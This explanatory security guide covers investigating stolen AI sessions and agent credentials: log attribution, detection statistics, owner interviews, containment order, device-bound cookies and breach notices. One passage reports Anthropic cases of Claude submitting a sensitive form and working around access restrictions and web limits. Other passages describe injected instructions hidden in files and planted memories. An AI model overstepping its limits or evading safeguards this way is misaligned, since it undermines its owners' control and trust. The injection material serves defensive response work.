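Investigators can best tell the developer from the malware by finding out which program started the agent. A developer normally starts it from a terminal or an editor. In the nx attack, an installation script started it, which device security software can record. A malicious editor extension is harder to spot because the editor may also start the agent when the developer is using it. The investigator would then need a list of the extensions and the dates they were installed.

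### The owner or the owner's agent

An agent can also do something its owner never asked for without an attacker being involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In other cases Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, but in a company's logs these actions could easily look like an intruder testing what an account can reach. The best way to tell them apart is to check the prompt that set the task, since an agent that oversteps has usually started on something legitimate.

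ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which more than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly tell a person from an agent. Aembit, which commissioned the survey, sells access controls for agents, but the finding is plausible because agents often use their owners' logins. AWS warns that this makes agents and their owners impossible to distinguish in audit logs, and recommends giving agents their own identities. Auth0, which sells sign-in software, adds that an agent may run on a different device and network address from the person it works for. An employee's own agent can therefore set off alerts meant to catch intruders.

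Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) proposes scoring how strongly device security records link each action to an AI agent. An action by Claude's own program scores 90 to 100. If Claude controls the screen and edits a document in Word, the device records Word as the program responsible. Such an edit scores 50 to 79 if Claude had recently read the same file in the same user session. Actions scoring 30 to 49 need human review. The scores follow rules the company devised, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% probability. The company prefers device records to the AI vendor's logs because those logs come from the system under investigation.

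Microsoft's sign-in logs can sometimes establish whether an agent acted. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber describes a case in which an agent emailed an outside executive on an employee's behalf, with the subject "Here is your invoice". The mail log listed a Microsoft address as the source. Graeber used the token and request identifiers to find the same event in the Microsoft Graph log, which contained the true source address. Graeber then used the token identifier to find the sign-in record, where one field identified the program as an agent and another identified the account it was acting for as an ordinary human account.

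Microsoft provides no explicit label for an agent acting with an employee's authority, so Graeber worked out what the log fields meant by reproducing each type of agent sign-in and comparing the logs. The fields show that an agent sent the email with the employee's authority, but investigators still need the prompt to establish whether the employee asked for it.

Microsoft's Copilot logs also help investigators tell whether malicious instructions came from the user or from a document. The JailbreakDetected flag applies to a prompt, while XPIADetected applies to a file or other resource that Copilot read and marks suspected instructions hidden in it. An investigator who finds only XPIADetected should find out who wrote or changed the file before questioning the user. The user could still be responsible, since they could have planted the file.

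### What two signals prove together

Because stolen sessions are rare, most alerts from a single rule are false, but requiring a second signal can make most alerts correct. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 20,000 sessions a day and thieves are using 4 of them. Suppose also that a rule that flags a new device on a new network catches 90% of stolen sessions and fires on 1% of honest ones.

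| Sessions flagged per day | Stolen | Honest | Share that are stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device and network | 3.6 | About 200 | 1.8% |
| New device and network, with a probing signal | 1.8 | 0.2 | 90% |
| New device and network, without a probing signal | 1.8 | About 200 | 0.9% |

The second row adds a probing signal that appears in half of stolen sessions and 0.1% of honest ones. Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before any alert, the odds that a session is stolen are 4 to 19,996, or about 1 to 5,000. The first rule fires 0.9 / 0.01 = 90 times as often on stolen sessions, which raises the odds to about 1 to 56. The probing signal is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500 times as common in stolen sessions, which raises them to 9 to 1.

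This approach misses 2.2 of the 4 thefts. A thief who only wants free computing may write ordinary prompts and so never trigger the second signal. The third row also shows that a quiet session may still be stolen, with a probability of 0.9%, about 45 times that of a session picked at random.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a site with a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless records, at most about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about the alarms well before accuracy fell that low.

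#### If the signals are not independent

The 90% figure is based on the assumption that an honest person with a new device is no more likely than anyone else to trigger the probing signal. This is probably false, because security testers probe models as part of their job and often work from newly built machines on rented networks.

About 20 honest sessions a day trigger the probing signal. If the two signals are independent, only 0.2 of those sessions also involve a new device and network. But if 10 of the 20 are testers on fresh machines, they trigger both signals. Each signal's error rate is unchanged, but the combined alert now flags 11.8 sessions, of which 1.8 are thefts, so it is right about 15% of the time. If all 20 were such testers, it would be right less than 10% of the time.

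The overlap between the two signals matters much less in stolen sessions than in honest users' sessions. If one signal appears in 90% of stolen sessions and the other in 50%, between 40% and 50% must show both, which is 1.6 to 2 a day. A company should therefore count how many confirmed-innocent sessions triggered both signals last month, because multiplying two separately published error rates will not give the overlap.

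*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses rules for waiting after a signal, since acting on every signal takes a lot of work and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting for a second signal is riskier with a stolen AI session, because the thief can copy documents in the meantime. Sending the 200 or so people with a new device a short automated message asking whether the device is theirs takes very little effort.

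### Writing style, language and working hours

If the provider kept the prompts, an investigator might compare them with the owner's usual writing. Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, measured how well this works. They took 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 users in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The median prompt was 98 characters long. When the writer was certain to be among the candidates, their best system named the right person 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

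An investigator's question is harder because the writer may be a stranger. In that test, the best system made errors 38.1% of the time when the researchers set it to reject genuine users as often as it accepted strangers. At that error rate, a mismatch is 0.619 / 0.381 ≈ 1.6 times as likely if a stranger wrote the prompt as if the owner did. An investigator who started at even odds would then put the chance of an intruder at about 62%, which is far from enough to clear or blame anyone.

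A stricter setting accepted 1% of strangers but only 16.6% of genuine users. At that setting, a match would be fairly good evidence that the owner was at work, but a mismatch would be almost no evidence of an intruder, since the system also rejects most genuine prompts.

The test may understate what is possible in a real case. Patel and colleagues compared each stranger with every known user and kept the closest match, while an investigator compares the prompts with one owner. They also used network addresses to decide which prompts came from the same person, which can group prompts incorrectly. But they found that people's style shifts with the task, so someone trying to break a model's safeguards will not write as they do when drafting a sales email. Style is also easy to remove. After another model paraphrased the prompts, the system named the right user only 42.9% of the time. Many honest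 employees also use AI to polish their writing.

Some products monitor how a person behaves on the device throughout a session. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) warns that this method depends entirely on the quality of the profile built beforehand, and that stress, injury or new habits can change someone's behaviour. The method also requires recording everything the employee does, even when nothing is wrong.

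Investigators often use language and working hours as clues in intrusion cases. The Japan Times (2015) reported that the researchers Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan had warned that attackers can plant both to mislead. Prompts in a language the owner cannot read are worth asking the owner about, but the owner may have been translating a customer's letter, for example.

The hours when an account is active are better for detecting that one person could not have done all the work. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) had language models judge sign-in activity partly by its "circadian breaks", the daily gaps when people sleep. If an account is active for three days without a gap, a program or several people are probably using it, but half the explanations in the table would still fit. The study gave its models written descriptions of behaviour instead of raw logs, so its results may not apply to a company's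 real records.

Speed can suggest that an agent, rather than a person, was using the session. Netwrix's *System logs* (2026) points out that agents correct a failed command and retry it almost instantly. But thieves and employees both use agents, so speed alone doesn't show which of them was at work.

### Talking to the account's owner

A wrong accusation can get an innocent person fired. It also leaves the thief with access, because the company stops looking once it has someone to blame. Ending a session therefore requires much less evidence than disciplining its owner. Microsoft's rule is that investigators should assume a breach when nobody can confirm the activity. This is sensible for protecting an account, but it doesn't justify concluding that the owner lied.

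Analysts can often judge the prompts before they learn whose account they came from. Microsoft's insider-risk tool replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default, and Microsoft planned to let investigators read AI messages under those pseudonyms from mid-2026. The prompts can still reveal who the user is, since people often mention their own names, clients and projects.

The interviewer should telephone the owner on a number from the personnel records, or meet her, because an intruder may be reading her email and chat. The interviewer can start by saying that her account did something unusual and that there are several possible reasons. The interviewer should then ask her to describe the evening in her own words, including which devices she used, which agents or jobs she left running and who else knows the login. If she mentions an overnight job before anyone has told her the time of the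 searches, that is much stronger evidence than if she agrees after someone suggests it.

The interviewer should show the owner the suspicious log entries only after that, mixed with a few that are certainly hers. If she fails to recognise her own ordinary prompts from that day, her failure to recognise the suspicious ones is weaker evidence of an intruder.

A denial alone is weak evidence, because both guilty and innocent people deny things. Security Risk Advisors expects "it must have been the AI" to become a common excuse. It is also sometimes true, and the investigator can test it by checking whether an agent was running and what started it. The interview is most useful for gathering details that the investigator can check against the records. If it might lead to discipline, the company should get employment advice first.

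### Stating how sure the investigators are

US intelligence agencies have a standard for wording uncertain judgements, *ICD 203*, that suits this work well. This directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence assigns a range of probability to each phrase for likelihood.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
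| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates confidence in the basis for a judgement from likelihood. An investigator might consider theft very likely but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on one log with gaps. The National Intelligence University found that most agencies used high, moderate and low confidence but disagreed about the criteria. It also found that putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence confused senior readers.

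An investigator can avoid both problems by stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences and giving the reason for the confidence level. For the searches at two in the morning, the report might read: "Someone other than the account's owner very likely made these searches. Confidence is moderate because the home computer's records are complete but the provider has not confirmed which session was used." The report should also list the remaining explanations and the record that would settle each one. If the likelihood comes from a calculation like the one above, the report should state the assumptions, since a different guess about testers moved the answer from 90% to 15%.

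### The user of the session and the group behind it

Ruling out the owner does not identify who was responsible. Lin separates three answers to who carried out an attack: the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. In his example, an attack on a US defence computer comes from the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, which a man in Greece is controlling. He is a Chinese citizen in a Russian crime group whose leader is a friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Finding the Arkansas computer is fairly easy, but it reveals almost nothing about what part, if any, the officer played.

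Investigators need different answers for different decisions. An employer deciding whether to discipline an employee needs to know whether that employee sent the prompts. The provider wants to find the operator's other accounts, and a government considering sanctions needs to identify the responsible party.

Resale makes each step less certain, because the thief, seller and user of a login may be different people. A prompt about one company's chip designs may reveal the interests of a transfer station's customer without revealing anything about the station's owner. Anthropic connected accounts to particular laboratories partly through request metadata that no single customer could have seen.

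The judgement about which group was responsible therefore needs its own likelihood, confidence level and evidence. A company can be almost certain that its employee is innocent and have no idea who used her account, in which case its report should leave the intruder's identity open.

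## Ending the access, cleaning up and reporting

A company can end a suspicious session before it knows who was using it. An employee signed out by mistake needs only a minute to sign in again, whereas every extra hour lets an intruder open more documents and run up more charges. In a post on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft advises stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel.

### When to watch first

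The argument for waiting is that ending one session warns the intruder. If he also has an API key that the team has not found, he can switch to it, and a few hours of watching might have revealed that key.

Watching the intruder makes sense only if the team can see his requests as he makes them and limit what they reach. Few customers of a hosted AI service can do both. A team that wants more time can leave the session open but make it less useful by disconnecting the account's tools, lowering its spending limit and removing it from shared projects. Someone with the authority to accept the risk should set a deadline for ending the access, perhaps four hours away. If the team finds several stolen credentials, it should revoke them all within a few minutes so that the intruder cannot use one to replace another.

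A provider has a better reason to watch, since one stolen key may lead it to a transfer station that holds thousands. But during the delay, the key's owner faces more charges and may have data exposed. The provider can often block that key and study the traffic it has already recorded.

### The order of actions

| Step | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|
| Save the evidence that will vanish, such as the list of active sessions and the laptop's memory | Ended sessions may drop off the list, and switching off the laptop erases its memory |
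| End the sessions and cancel the refresh tokens | This stops copies on machines that the company cannot reach |
| Disconnect the device from every network, but leave it switched on | Malware can no longer send out data or relay an intruder's traffic |
| Copy the disk, then clean or rebuild the device | Malware that remains can steal the next login |
| Change passwords and replace keys from a clean machine | Malware on the old machine could copy the new ones |
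| Sign in again, restore payment cards and tools, and keep watching | Renewed activity would mean that the team missed something |

Ending the access should take minutes. If a stolen key is costing $1,000 an hour, the team should revoke it immediately, because the provider's records of its use will usually survive the revocation.

If the intruder is working through the employee's own laptop, responders should disconnect it before ending her sessions. A forced sign-out prompts her to sign straight back in, and the malware can then copy the new session. Someone should phone her first and tell her to leave the laptop alone.

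The team should also check how many people a revocation command affects. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, gives commands that cancel the tokens of every user in an organisation and warns that this may disrupt operations. Cancelling every token might be justified if an intruder had taken over an administrator's account, but doing so for one stolen session would sign out the whole company, including the investigators.

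Microsoft's post describes remedies in stages. The first stage aims to reduce active harm within an hour, and the second to widen the search and the fixes over the next day. Microsoft wrote this mainly about models that produce harmful output, but the timetable suits stolen sessions too. An hour is enough to revoke a known session, and investigators can use the next day to find the others. Microsoft treats blocklists as a temporary measure because adversaries adapt.

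### Why a password change may not end a session

A signed-in session no longer depends on the password. Some services end every session when the user changes her password, but others leave them running.

Users of personal Claude accounts, for example, sign in through Google or an emailed link. A web session lasts 28 days, and while it is in use, Anthropic extends it every hour to 28 days from that moment. A thief who opens the site once every three weeks could therefore keep a stolen session alive indefinitely. Changing the email password would stop the thief from requesting a new sign-in link, but would not by itself end the existing session. The owner has to end it with the "Log Out" button in the account settings, and the phone apps do not have this button.

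Ending sessions at the identity provider may not be enough either, because the application keeps its own session, as Microsoft notes. In the forum post *Google Account session persists even after revoking all active sessions*, a user reports that the coding tool Cursor kept working after they had ended every Google session. In *Unable to Remotely Sign Out All Antigravity Sessions*, another user reports changing a Google password and revoking the app's access, but finding no way to sign Google's coding tool Antigravity out of every device. These are individual reports, and the companies may have changed their products since. A team can test the services it uses by signing in to a test account on a spare browser, revoking the account's access and timing how long the session keeps working.

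Signed tokens cause a different delay, because a server may keep accepting one until it expires. Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default. If an administrator cancels the refresh token at 10:05, an access token issued at 10:00 may work until 11:00, though the intruder cannot use the refresh token to get a new access token.

Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation, in which Entra and the services that accept its tokens notify each other of security changes almost as they happen, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, a service can refuse their token even if its signature is valid and it hasn't expired. Graslie warns in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that these notifications can take about 15 minutes to arrive, although rules about network addresses take effect almost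 at once.

The remedy covers only services that have adopted it. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says the first version focuses on Exchange, Teams and SharePoint Online. An administrator who cuts off an employee's Microsoft account should therefore end the employee's ChatGPT or Claude session separately, and assume the exposure continues until the last token expires.

### The Claude session thefts of August 2026

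In the last week of August 2026, Anthropic emailed Claude users whose sessions someone had stolen and used. It blamed the thefts on six general-purpose infostealers, including Vidar and Lumma on Windows and Atomic Stealer on Macs. According to Paganini, Anthropic thought the intruder had only recently begun picking Claude sessions out of data the malware had already collected.

Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* explains that Anthropic removed the cards because an intruder in a session with a saved card can buy extra usage. Removing the card limits the loss if the intruder gets back in, but the subscription then lapses at the end of its billing period unless the owner adds a card again.

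These steps did not remove the malware from users' computers. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* quotes Anthropic telling users that "your next login session could be stolen the same way." The malware can copy the new session's token from the same place as the old one. Anthropic also warned users that it might sign them out again if it saw more suspicious activity.

According to Zorz, Anthropic advises users to first scan for malware and remove it, then set a new password and a second factor on the email account they use for Claude. Next they should change any passwords saved in their browsers and check their card statements, and only then add a payment card to Claude again. Zorz adds that they should sign out of their other online services and back in, since the malware probably copied those sessions too.

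The advice is sound for someone with only one computer, but a full scan can take hours, during which the thief may still have the victim's email session. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access*, a notice from Thailand's national response team, recommends changing passwords from a secure device. Since the malware was on computers, most victims could have secured their email from a phone straight away, without waiting for the scan. They still had to clean the computer before signing in on it again.

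A scan can also miss malware, so a company should rebuild an infected work laptop if it can. A home user who can't rebuild their computer should at least keep checking Claude's usage page for several weeks.

Anthropic did not say how many users were affected, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic почала примусово виходити з акаунтів користувачів Claude* (2026), and did not answer Engadget's request for comment. It called the intruder a "bad actor" without naming anyone. News reports of the email describe stolen usage but mention no finding on whether the intruder read anyone's chats. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* mentions privacy breaches, but it is an AI-written summary of news coverage and so is poor evidence that any occurred. A victim should assume that the intruder could have read the chats, and should check them for passwords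 and other people's data.

### Connected tools, chat histories and agents

Signing out of the AI service leaves several other things that an intruder may have copied or changed.

| What remains | What to do |
|---|---|
| Logins for coding agents | Remove them separately, on every machine |
| The AI service's browser extension | Disable it in each browser profile and check whether it is still signed in |
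| Connectors and MCP servers | Remove unfamiliar ones, and cancel the credentials at the service they connect to |
| Chat histories and uploaded files | Export them, list the secrets they contain and replace those secrets |
| Stored memories, custom instructions and project files | Compare them with an older copy and remove anything the owner did not write |
| Scheduled tasks and shared links | Cancel any that the owner does not recognise |
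| The agent's configuration folder | Restore it from a copy made before the infection |

Removing a connector from the AI account does not necessarily cancel the token it uses. If a thief copied a GitHub token from an agent's configuration file, the owner has to revoke it at GitHub.

The owner should export the chats before deleting any, because they may be the only record of what the intruder could read. Deleting them afterwards reduces the damage from a future theft.

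Memories and project files need checking because a model may follow instructions it finds there. An intruder could add a line telling the assistant to include a certain web link in every report, and the assistant might keep including it long after the intruder had lost access. Custom instructions are usually a page or two long, so they take little time to read in full.

On a Mac, the system keychain may not have protected an agent's login. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026) reports that, according to the security company Silverfort, any program on the Mac can silently read Claude Code's login from the keychain, including its refresh token. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability and closed the report as out of scope. It is safest to revoke the login after any infostealer infection, even though the two companies disagree.

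The browser extension may stay signed in after its owner logs out of all devices, and its login may not appear in the account's lists, according to user reports cited in Aident AI's *Claude for Chrome Still Logged In After Logout?* Aident sells software for managing agents' connections, and Anthropic's description of the logout button makes no exception for the extension. The owner can check by opening the extension after logging out, without sending a prompt. If it is still signed in, she should disable it and ask Anthropic to cancel its tokens, because removing the extension would not cancel tokens that someone else has copied.

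As a final check of the clean-up, Aident suggests stopping every agent, scheduled task and connector, then watching the usage meter after its next reset. A flat meter is encouraging, but it would also stay flat if an intruder still had access and was asleep or had run out of buyers.

### When stopping an agent does more harm

Suppose a retailer's AI agent is issuing 300 refunds when the security team learns that someone has stolen its API key. If the team kills the agent after it has paid a refund but before it has recorded the payment, the next run may pay the same customer twice.

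AWS's Saul says that this kind of containment can cause more damage than the attacker. Besides discussing agents, he says that rolling a model back to an older version can break services that depend on the newer one, and that isolating the database from which a model retrieves documents can take down a live product. He blames improvisation, since customers often don't start working out what each component does for the business until the incident is under way.

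Saul's remedy is a decision tree for each AI component, written in advance. It sets out what the component does for the business, the ways to contain it, what the business would lose with each, and who may accept that loss. The options include revoking a credential, going back to an earlier version, and switching to a fallback. Saul also includes what the business would lose by doing nothing. He wants security staff, machine-learning engineers and business managers to test the tree together. Part of the retailer's tree might look like this.

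| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the intruder controlling the agent itself? | Stop it at once and check its unfinished refunds by hand | Let it finish the current refund, then pause it |
| Can the stolen key reach stored files or customer records? | Delete the key now and accept the outage | Continue to the next question |
| Can the company restrict the key to its own network addresses? | Restrict it, which shuts out the intruder's machine | Continue to the next question |
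| Is a replacement key ready? | Switch the agent to it, then delete the old key | Hand refunds to staff and delete the old key |

The order affects both cost and risk. Suppose that deleting the key immediately would stop the retailer's programs for two hours, at a cost of $5,000 an hour. Switching to a new key first would take 30 minutes, during which the intruder could run up $300 in usage charges. If those charges are the only risk, switching first saves about $9,700. If the key also opens customer records, the saving is probably not worth giving the intruder another half hour of access.

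A named person has to be available to make that choice at night. Saul recommends setting approval levels by business impact. For example, a duty manager might approve an outage of up to two hours but have to wake a director for anything longer.

### Binding a session to one device

Device-bound session credentials would make many stolen cookies useless. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, argue that no operating system can reliably prevent cookie theft with software alone, because advanced malware can read the files and memory where a browser keeps its cookies. The method therefore makes cookies expire quickly, though a thief can still copy them.

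When the user signs in, the website asks the browser to bind the session. The browser has a security chip create a pair of keys, sends the public key to the website and leaves the private key in the chip. The website then issues a short-lived cookie. When the cookie expires, the website sends a challenge, the chip signs it, and the website checks the signature with the public key before issuing another cookie. The user's request waits until this is done. If the cookie lasts ten minutes, a thief who copies it at a random moment has about five minutes on average to use it, and it will have expired by the time anyone buys it the following week.

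Google reports that session theft fell significantly where it used an early version, but Ackerman and colleagues give no figure. Browser support varies.

| Browser | Support |
|---|---|
| Chrome on Windows | Gradual rollout from version 145; Google announced public availability with version 146 in April 2026 |
| Chrome on Mac | Gradual rollout from version 147 |
| Microsoft Edge | Added in version 147, April 2026 |
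| Firefox | Mozilla's position was negative in October 2026 |
| Safari | Apple had announced no support by October 2026 |

The Edge entry comes from Microsoft, and the last two come from Corbado, a company that sells sign-in software. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme found that his Mac was in a comparison group where Google had switched off the part of Chrome that creates the key. Chrome showed no warning, and his session stayed an ordinary one.

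Websites have to support the method as well. Google switched it on for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows in May 2026, according to its announcement, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Administrators can check the binding in their audit logs. The binding protects the Google session that many people use to sign in to other AI services, but not the separate cookies that those services issue.

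#### What malware on the device can still do

The main weakness of device-bound credentials is malware that stays on the device. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), acknowledges that any program running as the user can probably still have the chip sign challenges. The malware could repeatedly request fresh cookies and send them to the intruder. Cleaning the device would end this, whereas an intruder who had copied an ordinary cookie could keep using it. Malware that has to keep running is also easier to find than malware that copies a cookie and deletes itself.

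Malware that is present when the user signs in may bind the session to a key that the intruder controls, so the user has to wait until after the clean-up to sign in again.

Malware could also exploit single sign-on. Many identity providers do not ask for a password if the user is already signed in, so the malware could quietly start a new session at the AI service and bind it to its own key. To prevent this, the draft makes both sites use the key created when the user signed in to the identity provider. In April 2026 Ackerman and colleagues still listed this protection among the features under development.

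Websites can also weaken the protection by accident. Google's developer guide, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, explains that Chrome may skip the check when the security chip is busy or the website's refresh page is unreachable. Chrome may then send a long-lived cookie instead, if the site has issued one. If the website accepts that cookie alone for sensitive actions, a thief can use it too. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme describes two faults that turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones at his company, Report URI, while everything seemed to work. A website that adopts the method should count how many of its sessions are actually bound.

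The method does not cover API keys or coding agents' login files. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* recommends protecting programs' access tokens with a related technique, Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession, which requires the program to prove that it holds a key. This adds little protection if an agent keeps the key in a plaintext file beside the token, since an infostealer can take both.

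### Limits on time, place and money

Short token lifetimes limit a thief's time only if he cannot renew the token. Ending sessions after a day of inactivity will not stop an intruder who uses a stolen session every day, so a service also needs a fixed maximum session length, after which everyone has to sign in again. To detect stolen refresh tokens, a service can replace the token each time a program uses it and cancel the whole series if anyone presents an old one. If the thief uses his copy first, the owner's program will expose the theft when it presents the old token. The thief may go unnoticed if the owner has stopped using the program.

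An IP address allowlist blocks most attempts to replay a stolen session from an intruder's own machine, and it adds almost no work for a server with a fixed address. Employees at home would have to connect through the company's VPN, and an intruder could still send requests through an infected laptop on that VPN.

Spending caps limit the bill. With a cap of $200 a day, a theft that goes unnoticed for ten days can cost at most $2,000. But an intruder who uses up the cap also stops the company's own programs, so each important program should have its own key and cap. Caps don't protect confidential data, because copying a customer list through a model might cost less than a dollar.

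A small company that can do only some of this should start with caps and allowlists on its API keys. Providers already offer both, and a company can often set them up in an afternoon, while device binding depends on browser makers and AI companies.

### What to send the provider

A report saying that someone hacked an account gives the provider little to search for. A useful one includes:

- the account or organisation identifier, and the identifiers of any keys or sessions involved;
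- the start and end of the suspicious activity in UTC, and how the company chose them;
- request identifiers, network addresses and user agents, with the owner's own marked separately;
- the charges in dispute, and usage before and after the sign-out;
- what the company has already revoked, and when.

A support ticket should never include the cookie, token or key itself, or a copy of the whole browser profile, because anyone who reads the ticket could then use them.

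The company should also ask the provider whether any other tokens for the account are still valid. The provider may refuse to answer for privacy or security reasons, but a written refusal helps explain a gap in the final report.

Malwarebytes advises Claude users to contact Anthropic's user safety address if usage keeps changing while Claude is idle, or if they find a charge they do not recognise. Business customers' contracts may give them a faster way to reach Anthropic, which they should look up before they need it.

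### Sharing indicators with others

The most useful indicators for other organisations are those that identify the intruder's tools without identifying a victim, such as the malware's file hash, the domain that received the stolen data, and a distinctive user agent. A jailbreak prompt can also be useful once someone has removed names and company details.

Network addresses need more care because the address an intruder used may belong to another victim whose computer he had turned into a proxy. The company should give the dates of use and describe the address as a relay if it suspects one. Hashing an address does not hide it, since IPv4, the older and still common format, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a computer can hash them all and find the match.

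Companies can send indicators to their national response team, such as CISA in the United States or ThaiCERT in Thailand. Many industries, such as banking, healthcare and energy, also have an information sharing and analysis centre where companies exchange warnings. AI companies have the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats to their models. A customer is unlikely to be a member, but its provider may pass the information on.

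Senders usually use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely a warning may be shared. Red is for the named recipients only, amber for people in their organisations and among their clients who need to know, green for the wider community, and clear for anyone. A company that wants its provider to warn other customers should not mark the report red.

US companies should check their legal protection before sharing threat indicators. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits over this sharing, but Congress let it lapse in the autumn of 2025 and then renewed it only temporarily.

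### Legal notices

Prompts often contain personal data, so a stolen AI session can be a notifiable data breach even if the intruder never accessed a database. The deadlines below applied at the start of 2026.

| Law | When it may apply | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, to the regulator; without undue delay to the people affected, if the risk to them is high |
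| EU NIS2 Directive | A significant incident at an organisation in a covered sector | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later |
| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | A breach of unsecured patient information | To patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| US securities rules | A listed company decides that an incident is material | Four business days after that decision |
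| California's data breach law | Someone takes certain kinds of unencrypted personal information about residents | To residents within 30 days of discovery, with some exceptions |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to regulators only for high-risk breaches. A company should check the regulator's website for the rule in force. It should also check its contracts and insurance policy, which may set shorter deadlines.

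Under the GDPR, a company has 72 hours to notify the regulator once it is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data, which may be well before it knows what the intruder read. If it becomes certain at 17:00 on a Friday, the deadline is 17:00 on Monday. The company can send what it knows and add the rest later. For business accounts, the customer must usually notify the regulator, and the provider must tell the customer without undue delay.

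The GDPR can exempt a company from notifying individuals if encryption made their data unreadable to the intruder. This exemption is harder to claim for a stolen session than for a lost laptop, because someone using the session sees the chats as their owner does, however well the provider encrypts its disks.

A missing invocation log makes it harder to decide whether to report a breach. For example, a clinic may be unable to tell whether an intruder opened chats about patients. US health privacy rules generally presume that impermissible access is a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The clinic might do so with tool-call records showing that the intruder opened no patient files. Without them, it may have to notify every patient whose details were in the chats.
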